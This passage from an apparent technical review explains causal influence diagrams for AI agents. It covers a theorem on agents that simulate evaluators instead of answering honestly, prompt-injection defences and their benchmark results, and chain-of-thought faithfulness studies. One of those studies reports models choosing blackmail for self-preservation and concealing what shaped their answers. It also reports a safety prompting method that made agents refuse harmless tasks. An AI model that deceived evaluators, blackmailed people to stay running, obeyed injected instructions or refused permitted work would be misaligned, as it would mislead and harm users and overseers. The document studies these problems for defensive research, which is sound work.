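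3. Consider an agent that is optimal for Ũ under all conditions, inside and outside training. By step 2, it is also optimal for U throughout training.
4. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce this one.
5. Under some other conditions, the evaluator makes predictable mistakes. The agent repeats them, although its own model of the world points to the right answer.

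The system that ran past the coin in CoinRun is an example of the same pattern.

Economists know many rules that make honesty the best strategy. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, bidders do best by bidding what the object is worth to them. Friedl and colleagues argue that such rules work only while they are in force, since the auctioneer has to hand over the object. A deployed language model usually receives no reward for an answer, so its training must have given it a goal that leads to honesty without one.

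### What the theorem assumes and what it leaves open

The proof relies mainly on indifference. Friedl and colleagues call a training strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Under the theorem, developers who can't rule out the simulator can't be certain of getting an honest agent. The theorem gives no probability for either outcome. Real training methods favour some solutions over others that score equally well. If developers had good grounds to believe that their method favours honest systems over simulators, it would not be indifferent, and the theorem would not apply, even if all the feedback concerned behaviour. The formal result is therefore somewhat narrower than the summary. However, nobody has yet shown that any method favours honest systems in this way, and simulating an evaluator could turn out to be easier to learn.

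The framework also simplifies the problem in several ways:

- The agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and a question always refers clearly to one of them. An advanced system might have no concept that corresponds to the question.
- The agent makes no mistakes about what it observes, and makes the best possible use of its model.
- Questions ask for the value of a variable, and the agent answers with a single value. Questions about causes, and answers such as "60 per cent likely", are outside the framework.
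- The evaluator's guesses come from a correct model of the world, which Friedl and colleagues themselves call overly optimistic.

Most of these assumptions make the developers' task easier, so the risk of getting a simulator is unlikely to disappear when the assumptions don't hold. Two supporting results, on when honesty and truthfulness coincide and on predictable mistakes, also require that the decision not affect the score through anything else in the environment. A debater's statement breaks this condition because it changes the judgement. The impossibility theorem doesn't need the condition. Friedl and colleagues say their results also cover systems designed to answer questions without pursuing goals of their own.

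Developers can reduce the risk by making fewer variables latent. With a sunshine recorder, for example, they can check answers about sunshine directly. Debate and amplification have a similar purpose, since they help evaluators judge correctly in more cases. But the theorem still applies as long as the evaluator would err somewhere outside training.

Developers can also plant faults that ordinary reviewers would miss and see whether the system reports them. A system that imitates ordinary reviewers would fail this test. But one that imitates the people who planted the faults would pass, and might still say "correct" when it finds a fault that nobody planted. So the test can expose some simulators, but passing it doesn't prove that a system is honest.

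Methods that look inside the model are a more direct way around the theorem. An honest system and a simulator can give identical answers throughout training but compute them differently. The honest system reports its estimate of whether the code works, while the simulator predicts what the engineer will think. If developers could tell these computations apart, they could reward the honest one and would no longer be indifferent between the two. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback from interpretability methods, which try to read a model's internal states, and on testing these methods with models that have known hidden knowledge. They offer no solution and warn that a system's beliefs may not be interpretable. In the diagram, this feedback would need a new node for the internal state that developers measure, with an arrow to the score. The modeller would then have to ask whether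 training could change the measurement without making the answers more honest.

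## Testing the diagram on the running system

In the hotel diagram, the arrow from the hotel pages to the summary means that the pages may affect what the summariser writes. To find out whether they do, an engineer has to change the pages and see whether the summary changes. A component's measured influence is the change in the output when a test alters that component and holds the rest of the system fixed.

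Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a procedure of this kind for agents and builds it on causal influence diagrams. With a control added from Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, the steps are:

1. Record a run in full, including every prompt, model output and tool result.
2. Return the system to its state just before the component comes into use.
3. Alter the component and leave all earlier steps as they were.
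4. Rerun the later steps many times and count how often the output differs from the recorded one.
5. Do the same number of reruns from the same point with nothing altered.
6. Subtract the rate in step 5 from the rate in step 4.

Step 5 is necessary because a language model rarely produces exactly the same output twice. Shah points out that a hosted model's answers vary even at temperature 0, the setting that always picks the most probable next token, because rounding errors depend on how the provider groups requests. Canale and Soulis study whether a model that reads the log of a failed agent can rescue the run by replacing one action. They subtract the success rate of placebo reruns, which repeat the agent's own action, from the success rate with the replaced action. Of 78 failures that had looked systematic, they discarded 16 because the agent succeeded in at least two of five placebo reruns.

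Returning a system to an earlier state is easy to get wrong. In the simulated office that Canale and Soulis built, the software repeats every earlier action and checks that each tool result matches the record byte for byte. Shah leaves out tools with real side effects. An engineer testing the hotel assistant needs a dummy booking tool, or the test will book 100 real rooms. *CausalFlow* (2026) follows the same sequence, but where it cannot execute the later steps, it predicts their results, which takes fewer resources but no longer tests the system itself.

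The steps to rerun depend on the question. To test the arrow from the pages to the summary, the engineer reruns only the summariser. To measure how the pages affect the booking by any route, the engineer reruns the booking model too. The engineer can also look for a missing arrow. According to the diagram, the pages affect the booking only through the summary. If the engineer changes the pages, keeps the recorded summary and still sees more changed bookings than in the placebo reruns, information is reaching the booking model by another route, such as a stored encoding from an earlier call.

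Shah's basic intervention has the model make one decision again with the same input. The model then remakes all later decisions too, so an early step can seem important only because a crucial step comes after it. Shah's rule is to blame the latest step at which a new choice still makes a statistically significant difference.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose an engineer removes one document from an assistant's input and reruns the assistant 50 times. The answer differs from the recorded one in 31 of these runs. In another 50 runs with nothing removed, it differs in 6. The excess is

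31/50 − 6/50 = 0.62 − 0.12 = 0.50.

The standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 50 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 50) ≈ 0.083, so the 95 per cent interval (1.96 standard errors either way) is about 0.34 to 0.66. The document clearly affects the answer, but without the second set of runs an engineer would have estimated its influence at 0.62 instead of 0.50.

With ten runs of each kind and similar rates (6 changes against 1), the interval for the excess would run from 0.14 to 0.86. Estimating a weak influence takes many more runs. If the true rates were 0.17 and 0.12, it would take about 380 runs of each kind to estimate the excess to within 0.05. The simple formula also fails when nothing changes, because it gives an interval of zero width. Shah uses the Wilson interval for single rates, which for 0 changes in 50 runs extends from 0 to about 7 per cent. Seeing no changes in a test is therefore not enough reason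 to delete an arrow.

Counting how many reruns differ from the recorded answer works badly if that answer was unusual. If an assistant picks hotel A nine times in ten but happened to pick hotel B in the recorded run, 90 per cent of unaltered reruns will differ from the record. Comparing how often the assistant picks each hotel with and without the document works better in such cases.

The 50 runs also concern a single request, so repeating them reveals little about other requests. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats the population of tests as part of the claim, because the reported number is an average over that population. An engineer who wants to know whether the document matters to users in general should sample many requests and count each request, rather than each rerun, as one observation.

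Testing many arrows creates false alarms. If 20 components have no influence, about one of them will still produce a 95 per cent interval that excludes zero. Canale and Soulis compared 13 models in 78 pairs, and no difference between two models remained statistically significant after a correction for this problem.

### What to put in place of the component

Removing a document is the simplest change, but replacing something in it is often more informative. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) test systems that answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. They replace a value, such as a date, with a false one throughout the passages, then ask the question again. If the model gives the false value, it used the passages, and if it gives the original value, it relied on memory.

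Across six models, between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the testable claims came from the model's memory. In the four larger models, at least 89 per cent of those claims still carried a citation. A standard check of whether a passage supports the claim did no better than chance at spotting them. Tests that removed passages were weak on all the models, and only slightly better than chance on some. After a passage is removed, the model may still get the same fact from another passage or from memory.

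An early version of the experiment changed the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled the measured reliance on memory. The size of the change also affected the results. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models, fell back on memory for 4.6 per cent of claims when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and for 16.3 per cent when it was 120 to 200 years off. A larger model from the same family detected many of the changes. In about a quarter of cases, its answer included the false date, the date from its memory and an objection to the source. A test that uses implausible replacements therefore partly measures how readily the model accepts them.

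### Two inputs that each look idle

Suppose two web pages both report that a hotel accepts dogs. An engineer changes this fact on one page, then on the other, then on both, with 50 runs each time:

| Altered | Changed bookings | Excess over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 of 50 | – |
| Page 1 | 7 of 50 | 0.02 |
| Page 2 | 6 of 50 | 0 |
| Both pages | 31 of 50 | 0.50 |

Someone who tested the pages only one at a time would conclude that neither matters, and might delete both arrows.

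In real documents, the same fact often appears in more than one place. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, examined questions about long reports with charts and tables. About a fifth of the questions, and 54 per cent of those about financial reports, needed a fact that also appeared outside the location the benchmark lists as its source. They then covered the listed location with a grey box, and in a separate test covered every copy they had found. Depending on the model, 41 to 56 per cent of correct answers stayed correct when only the listed location was covered, but not when every copy was. Covering random lines of the same area changed at most about 10 per cent of answers. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers for each model, but the effect appeared in all four models.

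Yuan and colleagues distinguish three conclusions that people easily confuse. If removing one region changes the answer, that region is necessary. If removing every copy of a fact changes the answer, the answer depends on that fact. Neither result shows which copy the model read. In the hotel example, the engineer can say that the booking depends on the dog policy, but not which page the summariser took it from.

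Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten pages have 1,023 non-empty subsets. The engineer can instead remove all ten at once. If that has no effect, the pages probably don't matter for this request. If it does, the engineer can put them back one at a time to see whether any single page restores the usual answer. If none does, the engineer should try groups, because some inputs work only together, like the encrypted exam result and its key. Yuan and colleagues automated the search for copies by having a model judge whether other regions state the same fact. Covering the regions it found closed 78 per cent of the gap between covering only the listed location and covering every copy in the study's annotations.

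Joint causes create the opposite problem, because each seems to account for the whole failure, as with the chain of three agents that could each have prevented the harm. Shah divides the effect using Shapley values, which average what each step adds over all possible orders of altering the steps. In an artificial system with a known answer, where two steps had to go wrong together, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91, and gave an irrelevant third step about 0. For the hotel pages, it gives page 1 a value of 0.26 and page 2 a value of 0.24, which add up to 0.50.

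### A test before every action

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, use an intervention test to protect a running agent from instructions hidden in outside text, such as web pages and emails. AttriGuard checks whether the agent would still make the same tool call if the outside text could inform it but had less power to command it:

1. The agent reads everything in full and proposes a tool call.
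2. A second model rewrites the outside text. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences and instructions into reports, so "Confirm by email" becomes "The page states that guests should confirm by email". A stricter setting also weakens claims that one thing makes another necessary.
3. The agent chooses again, with the same request and the same past actions but with the rewritten text.
4. If the second choice supports the proposed call, the software executes it. Otherwise, the agent receives an empty result and a warning to keep to the user's task.

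Step 3 replays the agent's original actions because two runs would diverge if the agent chose its actions freely in each. The agent might check the calendar first in one run and the inbox first in the other, and these harmless differences build up over a long task. With the past actions fixed, a different choice is much more likely to come from the rewritten text.

In step 4, the proposed call fails if the second run contains no call to the same tool. It passes if the second run contains a call to that tool with the same details, apart from formatting. If the tool is the same but the details differ, another model judges whether the proposed call fits the user's task. When He and colleagues required an exact match instead, the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 71 to 65 per cent, because agents often word the same message differently.

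Rewriting can lose details that a tool needs. When the agent acted directly on the rewritten text, which avoids the second run, it completed only 62 per cent of ordinary tasks.

He and colleagues tested the defence mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. The table gives results for two models, without AttriGuard and then with it:

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.3 70B |
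|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, average of four fixed types | 16.9% → 0% | 15.5% → 0% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 57.6% → 67.4% | 59.8% → 54.4% |
| Time per task | 11.5 s → 32.4 s | 14.2 s → 41.2 s |
| Input tokens per task | 11,924 → 12,804 | 22,770 → 45,419 |

The differences in ordinary tasks were nine more and five fewer out of 92, which could easily be due to chance. The time and token figures come from tasks under one type of attack. Gemini's token use hardly rose because the unprotected agent had spent tokens carrying out the attackers' tasks.

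He and colleagues also gave simulated attackers full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. The attackers succeeded in 4 cases with Gemini and 6 with Llama. Against the other defences in this comparison, they succeeded in 25 to 82 per cent of cases.

Long tasks are a weakness, because every legitimate call has to pass. If each call passes with probability 0.98, a task with 18 calls finishes without a false alarm only about 70 per cent of the time. Llama lost roughly 20 per cent of its performance on the travel tasks, some of which need that many calls. He and colleagues also excluded cases where the user intends outside text alone to determine what the agent does, for example by asking it to complete whatever is on a to-do list.

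### Influence and permission

Even when a user hands over much less, outside text may have to influence an action. Suppose someone asks an agent to send money to Alice but doesn't give her account number. The agent looks it up with a banking tool, and the tool's answer affects the transfer, as it should. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 matched cases like this one in *Influence Is Not Authority*, covering bank transfers, emails, calendar invitations and chat memberships. In one version of each case the user supplied a necessary value, and in the other a legitimate tool supplied it. The action, its effect and the user's permission stayed the same.

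They scored each action with a signal based on CausalArmor, another defence. The signal measures how much less probable the action becomes without the user's request, and compares this with the effect of removing outside text. If outside text matters more, the score moves towards "attack". Moving the value from the user to the tool shifted the score that way in all 24 cases with both scoring models. The average shift was 1.18 points with Llama and 1.01 with Gemma.

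The signal did contain information about attacks. When Ahad and colleagues changed the action to one the user had not authorised, such as paying Mallory instead of Alice, it looked more suspicious by a further 0.53 points with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. But on average, the harmless change of source had moved the score more than the loss of authorisation did. A threshold that flagged no authorised actions caught only 25 per cent of unauthorised ones with Llama and 38 per cent with Gemma.

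AttriGuard uses a different comparison, but it also did poorly on the matched cases. It blocked 113 of 240 authorised calls and 87 of 240 unauthorised ones. This difference of 11 percentage points could be due to chance, since the interval runs from 36 points fewer blocks for unauthorised calls to 15 points more. Of the calls that reached the judging model, it blocked 85 per cent of the unauthorised ones and 66 per cent of the authorised ones. However, more of the unauthorised calls had an exact match in the second run, and those calls passed without reaching the judging model.

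These numbers are consistent with the AgentDojo results. For those, He and colleagues counted completed attacks in a benchmark, whereas Ahad and colleagues built 24 cases to separate influence from permission, and those cases can't show how often the problem occurs in practice. In a further test on 14 ordinary tasks with text that conflicted with the user's request, AttriGuard reduced unauthorised outcomes from 17 of 70 runs to 2 of 70. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, the agent usually went on to do what the user wanted, but in all nine runs where it blocked an authorised call, the user didn't get the intended outcome.

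The lesson for diagrams is that arrows record influence and carry no information about permission. The arrow from the banking tool to the transfer looks the same whether the tool supplies Alice's account number or changes the recipient. A modeller who cares about permission has to write it down separately, for instance as a table:

| Part of the transfer | Who or what may determine it |
|---|---|
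| Recipient | The user |
| Amount | The user |
| Account number | The banking tool, for the recipient named by the user |

An intervention test can then check each row. If changing the text of a web page changes the recipient, the system has broken a rule. If changing the bank's record of Alice's account changes the account number, the system is working properly. The table is also a reason to split the transfer into separate nodes, because a single node would hide which part the outside text affected.

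### Does the written reasoning affect the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the diagram has an arrow from this text to the answer. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) tests that arrow by reversing the logic of the first reasoning step and letting the model continue from there. Another model then judges whether the new answer means the same as the old one.

In tests on GPT-4o, the answer stayed essentially the same for 92 per cent of general-knowledge questions and 96 per cent of science questions, but for only 20 per cent of mathematical ones. In one case, the experimenter inserted a premise denying that people cause global warming, and the model still gave nearly the same answer. Khanzadeh concludes that the reasoning is often "Reasoning Theater".

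The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest. The paper describes 500 queries, but its overall figure of 77 per cent comes from 30 traces, which gives a 95 per cent interval of about 59 to 88 per cent. The category figures can't come from those 30 traces alone, because a rate of 96 per cent needs at least 23 traces and a rate of 92 per cent at least 12 more, making 35. Khanzadeh also observes that the model often noticed the contradiction and corrected it in later steps. The later reasoning may have produced the answer in those cases, so, as with the two hotel pages, the test shows only that the model could do without the original first step.

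Other experiments deal with this in different ways. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step and cuts off everything after it, so that the model can't correct the error in writing. *RFEval* (2026) lets the model continue, but distinguishes open corrections from silent ones. The model's answer fits its reasoning if it writes "that last step was wrong" before giving the right answer, but not if it ignores the altered step without comment.

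In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) removed a sentence from a model's reasoning by having the model write a different one, and repeated this until the idea no longer reappeared later in the reasoning. In one scenario, models sometimes blackmailed someone and wrote that they wanted to preserve themselves. These statements disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly affected how often the models chose blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more effect. A monitor that looked only for talk of self-preservation would therefore track statements that have little influence on the decision.

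They also found that handwritten insertions had little effect on such decisions. Sentences that the model itself might have written in that position had much more effect, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. An edit may therefore have little effect because the model was unlikely to have written it there, so tests like Khanzadeh's may understate how much the reasoning matters.

Inserted text can have a large effect in other settings. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. When the reasoning was left unaltered, the expected name, Einstein in this example, appeared more than 99 per cent of the time. They then inserted a sentence at the start of the reasoning that gave a reason to leave that name out, and its frequency fell by 56 to 93 percentage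 points, depending on the model and the reason. When asked why the name was missing, the models seldom mentioned the inserted sentence if its reason was outrageous, and mentioned it 14 to 71 per cent of the time if the reason was plausible.

These models clearly used text in that position, but the inserted sentence was more like an order than an argument. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) addresses a similar concern in a model that chooses how to move through a scene. The paper keeps the model's own description and analysis of the scene and swaps only words such as "left" and "right". The edit therefore fits the surrounding text better, but a model that follows it might still be copying the last direction it read.

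*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) proposes stricter requirements. Changing a relevant reasoning step should change the answer, and giving the model the same amount of extra computation without that step's content should not have the same effect. This comparison is a useful control because reasoning may help simply by giving the model more time to compute. The answer also shouldn't be fixed in the model's internal state before the model writes the reasoning.

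A model's reasoning can affect its answer and still misdescribe what caused that answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint at a wrong answer, and selected 40 cases where it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the beginning of its reasoning into a prompt that contained the question but no hint. The more sentences they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. In a diagram, an arrow runs from the hint to the reasoning and another from the reasoning to the answer, even though the reasoning never mentions the hint.

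Together, the experiments support keeping the arrow from reasoning to answer, but its strength varies with the task. A model that remembers a fact has little need for its written steps, but in a long calculation those steps may be its only record of the intermediate results. An engineer should therefore measure the arrow's strength on the kind of task the system will do.

### Inside a single decision node

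All these tests treat the model as a single node with text in and text out, so they can't show whether its answer was fixed before it wrote its reasoning, or which layers the hint affected. To find out, the modeller has to split the node. If the model's weights are frozen, its internal states can be drawn as chance nodes, with arrows following the order of computation. Drawing each layer as a decision node would wrongly suggest that each layer makes its own choice.

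Activation patching applies the intervention test to these internal nodes. An activation is a set of numbers that one part of the network computes while processing a text. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) describes the method in terms of three runs:

- In the clean run, the model receives an input that produces the behaviour of interest.
- In the corrupted run, it receives a changed input, and the behaviour disappears.
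- In the patched run, it receives the corrupted input again, but the experimenter replaces one activation with its value from the clean run.

Suppose the clean prompt contains "The hotel welcomes dogs" and the corrupted one "The hotel bans dogs", and both ask whether a guest may bring a dog. Let m be the log-probability of "yes" minus that of "no". The share of the behaviour that a patch restores is

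R = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted).

If m is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, then R = 4/5 = 0.8, so the patched activation carries most of the information the model needs to answer "yes". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that R can fall below 0 if the patch moves m away from its clean value, or rise above 1 if the patch moves m past it.

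According to *reward-lens* (2026), copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that component is sufficient to change the result, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary. Redundancy is a problem here, as it was with web pages, because if two parts of the network both carry the dog policy, corrupting either one alone may leave the answer unchanged.

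The baseline is simpler than for a whole agent because the experimenter can read the next token's probability directly instead of sampling answers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which patches a model on 250 prompts, checks that patching nothing reproduces the original probability exactly. Any difference would point to a software fault. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends patching unrelated states as a control.

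Patching may put a network in a state that no real input would produce, much as a handwritten sentence may not fit a model's reasoning. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) is about this problem. *reward-lens* warns about it particularly when experimenters replace activations with zeros. A large effect then shows that the model reacts to an abnormal state, which may not be much evidence of how it normally works.

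Patching also takes a separate run for every component. A network with 32 layers and two main parts in each layer needs 64 runs for a single pair of prompts. Testing each of 1,000 token positions separately raises this to 64,000. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes attribution patching, an approximation that takes less computation, which researchers use to find promising components before testing those exactly. *Weight Patching* (2026) explains that activation patching shows where a signal takes effect during a run, so even an exact result may not locate the weights that produce the signal.

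These internal tests are the only ones available for some models. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* studies models that carry out intermediate steps in their activations instead of writing them down. Because there is no written step to edit, the experimenter patches the activation at each layer and position and checks whether this restores the correct answer.

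## Letting a language model draw and use the diagram

A person normally draws a causal influence diagram to study a system from outside. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, instead have a language model draw a diagram of its own task and read it before each action. Their method, Causal Influence Prompting, is for agents that operate a phone or run code, where a careless step can leak private data or delete files. It works as follows:

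1. The model receives the user's instruction and a list of the actions open to the agent. It builds the diagram by calling functions such as `add_node` and `add_edge`, which use the PyCID library. The prompt tells it to look for risks in the task and to label each utility node "helpful" or "safety".
2. A checker looks for faults such as loops and disconnected parts. If it finds one, it returns an error message and the model tries again.
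3. Software turns the diagram into text, listing every node and arrow with a short description, and puts this text in the agent's prompt.
4. Before acting, the agent has to name the node that matches the current stage of the task, consider how to be helpful, and explain the harmful consequences shown in the diagram.
5. After each action, the model compares the diagram with what the agent has just observed, and can add nodes and arrows or rewrite their descriptions.

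The last step addresses dangers that appear during a task. In one phone task, the user tells the agent to follow Brian's suggestion in a text message. The instruction seems harmless, but the conversation is about a theft. The updated diagram shows that following advice such as searching for ways to unlock a door would be illegal, and the agent refuses.

### Deciding whether to run a script

In another example, a user asks the agent to run a Python script that manages user accounts. The model drew this diagram, with the parents on the left:

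```
(nothing)                     ....> [execute code]
user instruction              ....> [reject task]
execute code                  --->  {successful execution}
execute code, reject task     --->  {unauthorised user creation}
```

According to the descriptions, running the code may complete the task but may also create an account without permission, and rejecting the task prevents this. An agent that reads them has a reason to refuse.

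However, the drawing has several faults as a causal influence diagram. No arrow runs from the instruction to "execute code", which implies that the agent decides whether to run the script without knowing what the user asked for. Executing and rejecting are options within one decision, so they should share a node. The harm depends on what the script does and whether the user has permission, but the diagram includes neither. "Unauthorised user creation" is drawn as a utility node, which would make it something the agent tries to increase, when it should be avoided.

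The graph has no loops or disconnected parts, so it passes both of those checks. Muhia's rule that every decision needs a direct link from the request would have caught the missing arrow, but not the other faults. A better version would be:

```
instruction, script                  ....> [run or reject]
script, run or reject                --->  {task completed}
script, permission, run or reject    --->  {no unauthorised account}
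```

Permission is now a latent variable that affects the score. Observing it may be worthwhile under the test for value of information, so the agent has a reason to ask the user before running the script.

### Results on three benchmarks

Hahm and colleagues compared the method with a basic prompt and with a safety prompt that the makers of each benchmark had designed. RedCode-Exec consists of 4,050 cases in which running the code could do harm, for example by deleting sensitive files. The agents refused the following shares:

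| | Basic prompt | Safety prompt | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 31% | 47% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 26% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22% | 42% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11% | 22% | 35% |

Even with the diagram, GPT-4o ran harmful code successfully in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent with the safety prompt. The tests include no harmless code, so they can't show whether the diagram made the agents better at recognising harm or just less likely to run code of any kind.

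MobileSafetyBench has agents control a simulated Android phone in 35 risky tasks and 35 harmless ones. With GPT-4o, the diagram raised refusals of risky tasks by 54 percentage points over the safety prompt, to 80 per cent. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward the latest message, which contains a verification code. With the safety prompt, the agent wrote that it should not share sensitive information and then shared it anyway, but with the diagram it asked for consent. However, success on the harmless tasks fell by up to 14 per cent with GPT-4o and Claude, mainly because the agents asked for consent before reading text messages, even when the user had told them to look something up in them.

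The gains were smaller on AgentHarm, which has 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts. With the diagram, GPT-4o refused 87 per cent of the harmful tasks, 13 points more than with the safety prompt. Many of these tasks are openly criminal, such as drug dealing, so the refusal rate was already high with the safety prompt. The agents also refused some of the harmless tasks, such as buying distilled water on the dark web. Hahm and colleagues regard this as consistent with putting safety first, although it counts as failure on the benchmark.

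Ten further phone tasks contained malicious instructions hidden in messages or posts. GPT-4o resisted seven of these attacks with the diagram and one with the safety prompt. Claude resisted ten with the diagram and seven with the safety prompt, Gemini resisted one and none, and Qwen resisted three in both cases. Gemini and Qwen sometimes added incorrect nodes to the diagram in response to the hidden instructions. Because the diagram goes back into the prompt at every step, such an error can keep influencing the agent after the malicious message has left the screen.

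The method roughly triples the cost of each action. It dates from when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were leading models. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication on newer models, so it is unclear how much of the gain remains.

### The graph or the extra thinking?

The agents with a diagram also received more instructions to think about harm. They were told to look for risks while drawing, spell out harmful consequences before each action and search every new observation for danger. An engineer could give all of these instructions without using a diagram.

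Hahm and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove or replace part of a method. Preventing the model from updating the diagram, the first ablation, made almost no difference on RedCode-Exec or AgentHarm, where the danger is usually visible from the start. On the phone tasks, refusals fell from 28 (80 per cent) to 13 (37 per cent). The safety prompt alone had led to about nine refusals, so the fixed diagram added only about four and the updates another 15. Each update included a separate model call to describe everything potentially risky in the latest observation, so much of the phone result may come from this extra check of the screen.

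In the second ablation, the cheaper GPT-4o-mini drew and updated the diagrams for GPT-4o. The refusal rate hardly changed on RedCode-Exec or the phone tasks, but fell from 87 to 80 per cent on AgentHarm. Neither experiment tested what happens when the arrows are wrong or missing.

To find out whether the arrows matter, one could compare these versions, using the same number of model calls and similar amounts of text:

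- the diagram as the model drew it;
- the same nodes with the arrows reconnected at random, and the arrow descriptions rewritten to match;
- the same nodes and descriptions without arrows, which is a list of actions, risks and goals;
- a written warning with no diagram, such as the instruction in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) to quit if the agent can't rule out negative consequences.

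If the agent did better with the original diagram than with either the rewired one or the plain list, the diagram's structure would be helping. If it did equally well with all three, naming the risks would probably be enough. The comparison should include harmless tasks, because otherwise an agent that refuses everything would get the best score.

Experiments need to control for the amount of text because extra context can make agents safer even when it is unrelated to safety. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven models up to 20 ordinary tasks before a harmful request. The share of safe responses rose in every model, by 9 to 52 percentage points, and the average gain on AgentHarm was 23 points. That experiment used different models and had completed tasks in the context instead of a diagram, so the 23 points aren't directly comparable with the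 13 that Hahm and colleagues found. But it shows that a gain of this size can occur without a causal graph.

Xu and Fu (2026) ran a similar comparison in *NoisyCausal*, using questions about causes and effects in short stories. A model that first extracted a causal graph from the story answered 81 per cent correctly. Accuracy fell to 65 per cent without a graph and 61 per cent with a randomly rewired one. Models can evidently use the arrows, and can do worse with wrong arrows than with none. However, the benchmark derives the correct answers from a causal graph, so a good graph supplies much of what the model needs. A graph may matter less when an agent has to refuse a harmful script, because recognising that the script is harmful may be enough.

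Stronger models may also get less from a graph in the prompt. In *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph*, Sun, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested graphs of what each player knows in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards. In the hardest situation, a weaker model chose the right move 80 per cent of the time with a correct graph, 10 per cent without one and 4 per cent with a false one. A stronger model stayed at around 20 per cent whatever graph was in its prompt. It reached 100 per cent when software used the graph to calculate the three best moves and made the model choose among them. These graphs showed beliefs rather than causes, but calculating with an agent's diagram may also help more than reading it.

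Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, gives a cautionary example from outside language models. An earlier version of the paper reported that a planner with a causal model committed 36 times fewer safety violations than a rival. Madapathi withdrew the claim after finding that, in every run, the model had learned a graph with no arrows. In the corrected experiments, causal structure helped when the model worked with the right variables, but by much less. On the larger test systems, the planner's excess violations were 0.41, compared with 0.53 for the best rival, on a scale where 0 is a planner that knows the true system and 1 is a planner that assumes its actions change nothing.

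### Do models draw correct causal graphs?

In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 open-weight models, for every ordered pair of variables in six published causal graphs, whether the first variable directly causes the second. The models usually drew far too many arrows. They called 40 per cent of indirect effects direct, which is like drawing an arrow from virus exposure straight to a positive test, skipping the infection. They also accepted 36 per cent of reversed arrows and 28 per cent of other arrows absent from the published graph.

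The models' stated confidence was of little help in identifying false arrows. When the models drew an arrow between two variables that were only indirectly related, or drew one in the wrong direction, they reported at least 80 per cent confidence in more than 80 per cent of cases. Agreement between different prompts or models was somewhat more helpful, but the difference was not statistically significant.

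Accuracy depended heavily on the graph. In a medical graph with seven variables, 61 per cent of the arrows the larger models drew were correct, although some models may have memorised this graph. In a graph with 186 variables, most with code-like names, about 2 per cent were correct. The larger models also missed 17 per cent of the true arrows in the small graph and 52 per cent in the large one.

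Models draw causal arrows more accurately when a text states the causal relations explicitly. Researchers often measure accuracy with an F1 score, which combines the share of drawn arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that the model finds. The maximum score is 1. On Xu and Fu's short stories, GPT-4 scored 0.85, but this fell to 0.74 when the stories hid some values and involved unmeasured causes. On real academic papers, the best model in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) averaged 0.535.

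Newer models may be considerably better. In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) give models a story and a dataset generated from a hidden causal graph, and ask questions that require working out the causal structure. Some questions have no answer, and the correct response is to say so. GPT-6 Astra passed 96 per cent of the tasks marked simply right or wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 69 per cent, but the provider's safety filters blocked some of its answers. The benchmark doesn't score the graphs themselves, and its stories are written to match the hidden graph, whereas an agent with an ordinary request has to supply many of the causal relations itself.

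Even with a correct graph, a model may misjudge how strong the effects are. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) gave four models published graphs and asked them to estimate the size of each effect. Three of them, including GPT-5.4, gave noticeably different estimates from run to run, even at temperature 0. When the researchers added a false arrow to one of the graphs, the error on one of the main measures decreased for GPT-5.4 but increased for the other three models.

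In *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue that when researchers infer causal graphs from data, agents should not supply arrows, choose their direction or constrain the search. Once a model's suggestions enter the calculation, nobody can easily tell whether an arrow in the result comes from the data, a common belief in the training text or the wording of a prompt. Under their proposal, agents may inspect data, explain methods, run the chosen algorithm and help interpret its output. An agent's suggestion counts as an assumption only if the user or an expert explicitly adopts it.

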